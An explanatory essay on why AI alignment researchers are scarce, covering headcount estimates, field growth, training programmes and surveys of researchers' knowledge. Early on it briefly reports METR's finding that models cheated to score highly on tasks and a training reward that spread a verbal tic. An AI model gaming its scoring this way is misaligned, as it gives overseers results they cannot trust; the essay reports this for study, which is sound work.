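# Why AI alignment researchers are scarce, and how field-building programmes try to train more

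## What is AI alignment, and what does building a research field involve?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI. For most of its history, alignment had very few researchers. Since about 2021, courses, student groups, bootcamps and research fellowships have emerged to recruit and train more, and their organisers call this work field-building. Many of these programmes reject most applicants, so it is not obvious whether researchers are scarce, or in what sense.

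### The alignment problem in one example

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the model produces many answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developers' intention shapes this process only through the score, so where the two differ, the model learns to produce answers that score well rather than answers the developers intended.

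OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a minor case of a training reward having an unintended effect. OpenAI had used the reward to encourage a playful style in the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT used to offer, but it also favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

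The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. During training, creature words became more common in those answers by nearly the same proportion as they did under the setting. OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop in which the reward makes a verbal tic more common in the model's answers, some of those answers are used in later training, and the next model produces the tic even more readily. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit.

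This habit harmed nobody. Any user could see it, but finding the cause still took months from the first clear sighting in November 2025, so a less visible habit could have lasted longer.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term goal misspecification for cases where the objective that developers set is an imperfect proxy for what they want, which fits the Nerdy reward. It uses goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system learns a goal consistent with its training data but wrongly applies it in new situations. The spread of the goblins fits this definition only loosely, since a verbal tic is hardly a goal. A model's ability to recognise what people want may not prevent such failures. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes models that cheated for high scores on METR's tasks.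 When asked afterwards, the models often acknowledged that users would not have wanted them to cheat.

Bengio and colleagues note that "alignment" can refer to the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict.

### Where alignment ends and AI safety begins

A perfectly aligned model could still be dangerous if it does exactly what its user intends and the user intends a cyberattack. AI safety therefore also includes preventing misuse, evaluating what models can do, securing the models themselves, and a good deal of policy work.

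Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest proposal, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find it appealing but argue that it is in tension with at least two trends in how the field's researchers and organisations think and talk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological paper, describes the field as a community whose intellectual roots include effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The paper distinguishes this community from "AI ethics", whose members stress well-documented harms that AI systems already cause. Someone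 who studies discriminatory hiring software would qualify under the simplest proposal, but may or may not be included in a count of AI safety staff, depending on who does the counting.

Most counts and most training programmes cover AI safety as a whole, partly because counts usually start from lists of organisations, and one organisation may do alignment research, evaluations and policy. A single project can also fit more than one category. METR's work on cheating, for example, uses evaluation methods and bears directly on alignment. Similarly, one introductory course can serve both a future alignment researcher and a future civil servant. A figure for "AI safety researchers" will therefore generally be larger than the number who work on alignment itself.

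### What field-building is

Field-building is work to enlarge or improve a research field, rather than to do its research. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on effective altruism's main discussion site, defines it broadly as anything aimed at growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, narrows this to developing talent and creating infrastructure. A field-builder might write a curriculum and teach it, match students with mentors, manage researchers, organise a conference or decide on grants. Some people do both research and field-building. For example, an academic who spends most of the week on research may also train dozens of students.

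The usual argument for field-building counts the working years it adds. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gives the example of a person who brings one equally talented friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career. That person has added almost a second lifetime of work to their own. The essay calls this the naive case, and it depends on how easily one can persuade people of similar talent. It also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise, a condition that 80,000 Hours attaches to its own version of the argument.

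Older sciences have less need for the term "field-building" because university departments routinely recruit students, teach them and supervise their first research. AI safety developed largely outside universities, and many of its training programmes do the work of a department. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, shedding academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

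### The usual route into the field

Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* follows newcomers stage by stage and notes where they drop out. He wrote it during a residency for people learning generalist skills, and he says that some of the "leaks" he lists are widely accepted while others are speculation by people who have attended or run programmes. The essay from Coefficient Giving adds short career histories of people whose work its author or her colleagues rate highly, so it shows that the route can work but not how many people try it.

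Newcomers first hear of the problem from a book, a video, a friend or a student group. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the research organisation Apollo Research, was in his first week at university in 2015 when someone handed him a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Many people stop at this stage, often because the video or article doesn't include a next step. Others find the forums too technical or the community's customs strange. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had concluded while still at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it mattered how it went, but he didn't know anyone was working on it. Roman suspects that mid-career professionals get fewer chances to think about the subject than students, who have plenty of time for entertaining videos and posts about it. University groups reach students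 too, though many struggle to stay active and find new leaders.

The next stage is an introductory course of part-time reading and discussion, which requires no prior research. Student groups often call theirs an "intro fellowship", though it has little in common with the paid research fellowships that come later. Some of these courses reject many applicants, especially those who know least about the subject. Others accept people but fail to interest them. Roman thinks uninspiring course material delayed his entry into the field by several months, and he has friends who lost time because a course mentor could not tell them what to do afterwards.

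To go further, a would-be researcher needs technical skill and evidence of it. A bootcamp, a short, intensive course built around exercises, can teach the skill, and a first small project can demonstrate it. Nadeau got his start by chance, when someone he met at a retreat offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed for six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood Research, the safety organisation that ran the bootcamp. Few people can count on a meeting like that, and not everyone can fly to California. Some try to skip this step and apply straight to MATS, a large research fellowship based in Berkeley and London. Roman thinks they have little chance without other experience, and the rejection puts some of them off applying anywhere else.

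A fellowship is usually paid and lasts months. The newcomer does research under a mentor, an experienced researcher who sets or approves the project. Places are few partly because each fellow takes some of a mentor's time. A fellowship can lead directly to a job. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood at a retreat, did his MATS fellowship at Redwood and stayed on as an employee.

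Others finish a fellowship and don't find a job. Roman describes "fellowship hopping", in which people go from one programme to another instead of taking a job. He says this puzzles him a little, because most of them are applying for jobs, and jobs are hard to get.

The last step is supervising others. 80,000 Hours describes a workforce with many early-career people and few seasoned managers, where experienced staff sometimes manage because nobody else can, whether or not they are good at it. Roman adds that running a large organisation calls for judgement that can take decades to acquire. But people advance quickly in a young field. Ryan Kidd, for example, took part in the MATS pilot, continued into its research phase, and sent one of the organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme. He has been one of its two leaders since late 2022.

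Few careers follow these steps in strict order. Hobbhahn was partway through a machine learning doctorate, and already doing grant-funded safety research on the side, before he went to MATS.

### A short history

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the AI safety community to the early 2000s. It began in a few small institutes, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005. Much of their work was philosophy or mathematics, and they had little contact with the laboratories building AI systems.

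That began to change around 2016. That year, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which framed several safety questions as problems in ordinary machine learning, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI started work at Berkeley. Machine learning students could now work on AI safety without leaving their discipline. But according to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017.

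Training programmes multiplied from 2021. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and MATS, originally a part-time project of Stanford students, both started that year. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, began funding the field. The funding stopped when the exchange went bankrupt later that year, but the community survived. Governments then became employers too. The British institute now called the AI Security Institute was among the first, in 2023.

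By 2025, more than a thousand people worked full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to public interest in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate field-building. That may well be right, but 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation, and no one can observe how the field would have grown without the programmes.

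### Three different shortages

When people say that AI safety is short of talent, they may mean that too few people know about the problem, that too few can do the research, or that there are too few positions and supervisors for those who can. Each of these shortages calls for a different remedy.

Nadeau's time at school shows a shortage of awareness. He already cared about the outcome and only needed to learn that the field existed. Talks, books and student groups address this shortage.

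A field has a shortage of ability when people know of the problem and want to help but cannot yet do the work. 80,000 Hours sees this in hiring, where some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. Roman similarly distinguishes the need for more good technical researchers from the need for more applicants. He believes a small share of researchers accounts for most of the impact, so he is unsure how much another researcher of middling ability would contribute. Bootcamps and fellowships are the natural remedy for this kind of shortage.

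The remaining possibility is that there are too few jobs. A commenter on Roman's overview argues that an organisation that gets 300 to 500 applications for a post and takes the top candidate may reject many others who are about as capable, and that some of them eventually give up and find work in other fields. If capable candidates are already available, more training would not help much, but more money, organisations and managers would.

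A fellowship that rejects most of its applicants may be turning away people who are not ready, or people who are ready but cannot find a position. Telling which requires more than the rejection rate. It requires evidence about the rejected applicants, such as how close they came to the standard and what they did next. The answer may also differ by role, since Roman reports plenty of enthusiasm for technical research and much less skill in outreach, general organising and information security.

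The shortages also make each other worse. With too few senior researchers to act as mentors, there are too few places for juniors, who then take longer to become senior. If places are the tightest constraint, a successful campaign to tell more students about alignment will mostly increase the number of people waiting for one.

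## How many people work on AI alignment?

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so every figure for the size of the field is an estimate. Stephen McAleese has published two of the more detailed ones. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, counting two people working half time as one FTE. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, which would mean that the field nearly tripled in three years.

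Both figures cover AI safety as a whole. The number of people working on alignment itself is hard to extract because McAleese sorts organisations into categories, not people. His 2025 table has 604 technical FTEs at active organisations. Excluding the organisations he lists under evaluations, AI security and forecasting leaves about 480. That number is only a rough guide, because it includes a large miscellaneous category and leaves out some evaluators who do study alignment.

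### How McAleese made the count

McAleese began with a list of organisations compiled from web searches, Google's Gemini Deep Research tool and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), a step he calls "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs, or 67 with 604 after he removes three that have closed. More than half have five FTEs or fewer, and the largest are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. The non-technical list has 49 organisations with 500 FTEs, and a tenth of those FTEs are at the European AI Office.

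Readers soon found mistakes in the first version. It listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, in two rows, one with 10 FTEs and the other with 40. McAleese replaced them with a single row of 30, and the technical total fell only slightly, from 645 to 629.

The estimates for individual organisations can be much less accurate. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's estimate of 10. Another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with his estimate of 30. The non-technical estimates can be too high. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, 25 FTEs, but a member of its staff replied that the centre covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the risks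 of very advanced AI.

Other people's estimates for the early 2020s depend heavily on judgement. In 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that about 100 people, in roughly ten groups of ten, were doing technical safety research, a third of McAleese's figure for that year. His colleague Benjamin Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated 400 FTEs, three quarters of them technical. That matches McAleese's 2022 count almost exactly, but Hilton's 90% confidence interval ran from 200 to 1,000. He also estimated, with high uncertainty, that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles.

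In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, Hilton says he counted only time spent on potentially existential risks. He left out, for example, machine learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that mainly serve other purposes. A broader definition would have given a larger estimate from the same evidence.

### People the lists leave out

The researcher from Berkeley had a more basic objection, that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many academics work on safety, some full time, without belonging to a group that uses the label. The count also includes some employees of safety organisations who do other things, but the researcher expected the undercount to be larger than this overcount. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the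 week on benchmarks and part on new alignment methods, but isn't included in his figures.

The same critic pointed to Chinese groups, and publication data support the complaint. McAleese's technical list includes one research group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output worldwide, ranks institutions by the number of English-language AI safety articles they published between 2019 and 2024. Tsinghua University is second with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences third with 494, behind Carnegie Mellon. ETO defines safety much more broadly than McAleese does, so many of these articles would not meet his standard, but at least some of the researchers who wrote them probably would.

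Another difficulty is that the frontier labs don't publish their safety headcounts. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column syndicated in Mint, Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for theirs. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic. That was a little over 3% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

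McAleese estimates only 85 full-time-equivalent technical staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, plus 20 in governance. Staff growth in the six months between this estimate and Glass.ai's may explain part of the gap, but the definitions probably explain more. McAleese tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Glass.ai also included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health, along with fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are paid for reporting flaws and are often not employees.

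Even so, three of the companies told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic argued that safety work is part of all its key teams rather than confined to one department. This is plausible, and McAleese admits a similar weakness in his own count, since many staff may work on safety some of the time. But spreading the work across teams also makes the claim impossible to check from outside.

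### How fast is the workforce growing?

McAleese fitted curves to his data to describe how the field had grown since 2010, and the curve for technical work shows growth of 21% a year. He needed each organisation's size in every year but had only the current sizes, so he assumed that each had always been as large as it is now.

The assumption produces implausible figures for the early years. Google DeepMind dates from 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs in the table, so the model includes 30 safety researchers there from that year. With 10 each at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, the total for 2010 is 50. One commenter recalled at most 30 people doing such research even in 2015, and McAleese accepted that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high. He suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation with one person and add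 staff steadily, as he had done in 2022, though this would fit badly where a group grew quickly and then levelled off.

Overestimates for early years make growth look slower than it was. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 headcounts avoids this problem. An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of about 26% a year. This rate is probably too high, because McAleese had missed or left out some organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022.

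The organisations in his table that were already open in 2022 have 386 FTEs, and growth from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year. This rate is probably too low, because it assumes that none of those organisations has hired anyone since 2022. The true rate for the listed organisations is therefore likely to be between 16% and 26%, which would mean the technical workforce grew by at least half in three years and may have doubled. At that pace, it would have reached 700 to 760 FTEs by September 2026.

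Another commenter argued from McAleese's revisions that his current count probably misses many people, perhaps equal to 50 to 100% of the number counted. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he raised that estimate to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if each new count finds people who had already been working on safety for years, the current one has probably missed some too. McAleese attributed the increase to finding more organisations and to newly assuming that staff numbers had stayed constant. That assumption cannot affect the 2025 figure, which uses current staff, so the past revisions overstate how many people are missing now. But the discovery of more organisations is a good reason to expect the 2025 figure to rise.

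McAleese's estimate of the number of people in non-technical work rose from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, which would be growth of 71% a year. Some of that growth is real, since the European AI Office, for instance, did not exist in 2022. But McAleese also counted more broadly the second time. In 2022 he counted researchers working to reduce existential risk, and after readers' corrections he put the Leverhulme Centre at about 4. In 2025 he put it at 25 and also included campaign groups such as Pause AI. I would not put much weight on the fivefold increase, or on the total of 1,100 as evidence that the field nearly tripled.

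### What publications add

Published papers can help identify people whom lists of organisations miss. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023.

ETO trained a machine learning model to find safety papers in a database of hundreds of millions of publications. It used a very broad definition of safety and warns that the model sometimes misclassifies papers. By this measure, safety research roughly quadrupled over the period, growing about 33% a year. It still made up only about 2% of all AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

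Those 45,000 articles come to about 7,500 a year. McAleese's 600 technical researchers would each have to write more than twelve a year to account for them, so ETO is measuring a different and much larger population. That population includes researchers at IBM, which has 241 articles in ETO's ranking of companies, and at the engineering firm Robert Bosch, which has 93. Neither company is on McAleese's list.

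ETO's figures also change between editions. American organisations contributed to about 13,500 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 30% of the total. In ETO's newer tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, they contributed to 11,829, or 21%. Because the newer period replaces 2018 with 2024, when more articles were published, the American total should have risen. It fell, which suggests that ETO changed its data or its classifier, so small differences between the editions probably mean little.

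A narrower, more recent classification, published in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four categories, which were AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. That share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and grew especially fast between 2023 and 2024.

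The project's team describes this as roughly a 25-fold increase, but there were only nine safety papers in 2019, so misclassifying a few would change the multiple considerably. The 2026 share is much more reliable because it is based on 999 papers. Its main weakness is the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as hallucination or fairness, which the team calls fuzzy.

The narrower definition gives a higher share than ETO's 2% for two reasons. First, ETO's data stop in 2023, before most of the increase. Second, ETO's figure is a share of all AI research, while the conferences mostly publish work on machine learning methods and are where safety researchers are more likely to send their papers.

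The conference data also indicate how much safety research concerns alignment in the narrow sense. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period. Alignment training has 457, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people can't easily check, has 164. Together, alignment training and scalable oversight make up a little over a quarter of the safety papers. Much of the rest concerns attacks on models and defences against them.

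### Most of the papers come from outside the safety organisations

The same team checked the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would barely change the results. The established organisations are publishing more each year, but output from researchers with no visible connection to them is growing much faster.

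MATS led the most papers over the whole period, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The order changes if a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, because lab researchers often join or mentor projects that others lead.

The number of papers doesn't show exactly how many people this adds, but a hypothetical gives a sense of scale. If each of the 804 unconnected papers took one person-year, the work would amount to about 800 FTEs, more than McAleese's entire technical count. At half a person-year each, it would amount to about 400. Either way, a count based on safety organisations would miss a large part of the research.

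The organisations' one-sixth share of conference papers is not a reliable measure of how much of the work they now do, for two reasons. First, they publish much of their work as reports, blog posts and preprints, which are not in the conference data. The data include only nine papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, although this is Redwood Research's main subject. Second, the team did not score how much each paper bears on the most serious risks, because it found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree. A paper on a narrow kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, therefore counts as much as one on detecting deception.

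### Few compared with what?

Alignment researchers' share of everyone working on AI is uncertain because there is no sound figure for the total. Todd estimated in 2022 that more than 100,000 people were working on AI capabilities, meaning on making systems more powerful. 600 technical safety researchers would be about 0.6% of that number. McAleese thought there were far fewer capabilities researchers, because he would include only those who advance the state of the art. The ratio can vary several-fold depending on the definition used.

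Growth rates are a little easier to compare. A commenter on McAleese's analysis noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine learning papers had been doubling roughly every two years. The commenter inferred that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than the technical safety workforce. This is loose evidence, since company headcounts include sales and support staff. If the inference is right, dedicated safety organisations have been shrinking relative to the rest of AI while safety's share of conference papers has risen. Both can be true because most of the new safety papers come from outside those organisations.

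McAleese also compared the field with large scientific projects, using figures from ChatGPT with web search. The Human Genome Project, for example, had about 3,000 researchers, which he took as a sign that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. A commenter replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. Neither point settles how many researchers alignment needs, since nobody knows how hard the problem is.

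### How much the uncertainty matters

Even large corrections to the estimate of 1,100 would not change its order of magnitude. Replacing McAleese's figures for the labs with Glass.ai's gives about 1,370. Doubling the count, as the most pessimistic reading of his past revisions suggests, gives 2,200. If instead only a quarter of the non-technical staff worked on the risks of very advanced AI, as at the Leverhulme Centre, the total would fall to about 730. Between 700 and 2,200 people therefore seems a safe range for the dedicated workforce in 2025, of whom probably hundreds worked on alignment itself.

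Safety probably remains a small part of AI research. Its highest share in any of these measures is 8.3%, at conferences where one would expect a high share. The counts do not show how many researchers outside the safety organisations work on alignment, or how much of their time they spend on it. This matters for the premise of scarcity, because a university researcher who already publishes on alignment may not need an introductory course or fellowship.

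The growth rate matters more than the total for newcomers who hope to join the dedicated organisations. The technical groups on McAleese's list grow by 16 to 26% a year, or roughly 100 to 160 positions, while by one estimate 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026.

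## How much do AI researchers and students know about alignment?

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover how dangerous respondents think AI might become, but seldom what they know about alignment. A respondent's estimate of the danger reveals little about that knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Both have argued about the subject in public for years, so neither answer comes from ignorance. But someone who had never thought about the subject might give the same answer as LeCun, and could learn far more from an introductory course than he could.

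Having heard of the risk, knowing alignment research and agreeing with its conclusions are separate things. There is plenty of survey evidence on whether AI researchers agree, but much less on what they know.

### What researchers believe

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it invited people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

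AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian financial news site, describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. On the same extinction question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

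The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%. If two in a hundred had answered lower, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the estimates were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

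Nine in ten people did not respond, so self-selection is a concern. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it obscured the topic in its invitations and offered respondents payment, which should have made the sample less dependent on people who already worried about AI. The effects of wording are harder to deal with. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. That change of wording moved the forecast by 56 years, so the estimates of extinction risk are probably unreliable too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 survey.

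Researchers do not usually rank extinction first among their worries. In another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reported by Portfolio.hu, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals, the item closest to alignment. These results are compatible with the median of 10%, since a researcher may think a disaster unlikely but not negligible and worry more about deepfakes.

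The survey also found that 72% wanted more research on AI safety, although only 34% thought a slower pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. The support for safety research suggests that the field is not hostile to alignment, but it does not measure how much respondents know about it. Researchers who had read only the news, and could not describe any safety research, could have given the same answers as those who had read the literature.

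### What researchers know

Field's survey is more useful here because it asked about familiarity directly. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated their knowledge of four AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". For each of seven concepts, the table shows how many respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Everyone was familiar with the eighth, machine learning algorithms.

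| Concept | Meaning | All respondents who had at most heard of it | Academics who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
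| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

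About 47% of researchers knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with only 23% for scalable oversight and 21% for instrumental convergence. The paper's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes researchers look less informed than they were.

Specialists in any large field are ignorant of much of it, so it is useful to compare knowledge of alignment terms with knowledge of machine learning terms. More than 40% of the sample had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, so the alignment problem was the better known of the two. Among academics, however, 63% had little or no knowledge of scalable oversight, compared with 26% for empirical risk minimisation. Scalable oversight is an active research topic, so this result is more worrying than ignorance of coherent extrapolated volition, which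 dates from 2004 and isn't needed for a great deal of useful alignment work.

Field measured how familiar respondents said they were with terms, which may differ from how well they knew the ideas. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% said they knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the usual name for the argument behind that claim. Some respondents had presumably reached the conclusion without learning the name, and others may have claimed to know terms they couldn't explain.

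### Does knowing more make researchers more worried?

Field found that respondents who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Those familiar with instrumental convergence, for example, were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The contrast looks larger on another question, where 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

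That 15% is probably about four people out of 25. The group also included some AI safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of the sample, but his occupation percentages fit 86 answers rather than 111, which would mean there were about eight of them. Their average scores suggest that none of them agreed with the statement about turning AI off. If they all knew scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. The gap would remain, but the group would have fewer than 20 people.

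Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people about to hear a talk on AI and extinction at Harvard, and found no significant link between their earlier exposure to the arguments and their estimates of the risk. This is only weak evidence against Field's suggestion, because people who know little and care little about the subject would rarely attend such a talk.

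One of Field's sceptical respondents argued that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own, and another that slow damage to society matters more than rogue AI. Someone who had read the alignment literature could hold either of these substantive objections. Another respondent said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. The argument from instrumental convergence does not require AI to be conscious, so a sceptic who rejects only the film version has not rejected that argument.

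Some respondents also combined concern about AI risk with scepticism. In Field's sample, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think the danger is exaggerated but still worth someone's time.

### What students know

There is less evidence on students. In 2024 the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 undergraduates whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% agreed, according to Kestin and Soares. In a national poll a year earlier, 70% of 1,001 American voters had agreed with the same statement. The Harvard students were less likely to agree even though they probably had more contact with AI than most voters. Neither poll measured what respondents knew,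 and the difference may reflect how each poll recruited them.

Computer science students are closer to the likely source of future alignment researchers. Weichert and Eldardiry's *Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* surveyed an undergraduate machine learning class at a large public US university in spring 2024. Only 41 students took part, but they made up 82% of the class, partly because they got extra credit for it. Self-selection is therefore a much smaller problem than in surveys with a 10% response rate.

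Nearly 93% of the students said they could explain in general terms how most AI technologies work, and about 80% said their AI courses included discussion of ethics. But only 52% thought their courses had prepared them to discuss and reduce the harms AI can cause, and 36% felt prepared for conversations about AI policy. Since 44% would consider a career in AI policy, some students were interested in the field but did not feel prepared to discuss it.

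The larger survey that followed, *Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), covered 117 undergraduate and graduate students in autumn 2024 and included follow-up interviews with 13. The interviews were about AI tools in the classroom, the ethical effects of AI, and government regulation.

The pilot's questionnaire did not mention alignment, loss of control or any research on either. A student could truthfully report that a course covered AI ethics after one lecture on biased hiring software. The high figure for ethics teaching is therefore weak evidence that students were taught about alignment, and the low figures for preparedness suggest that even the ethics teaching was not very deep.

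### Why knowledge stays thin

Alignment's reputation has probably discouraged some researchers from learning about it. Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people ignored the risks of very advanced AI or considered them science fiction. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts and found, according to Field, that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers. Early philosophical work on alignment offered them little of that.

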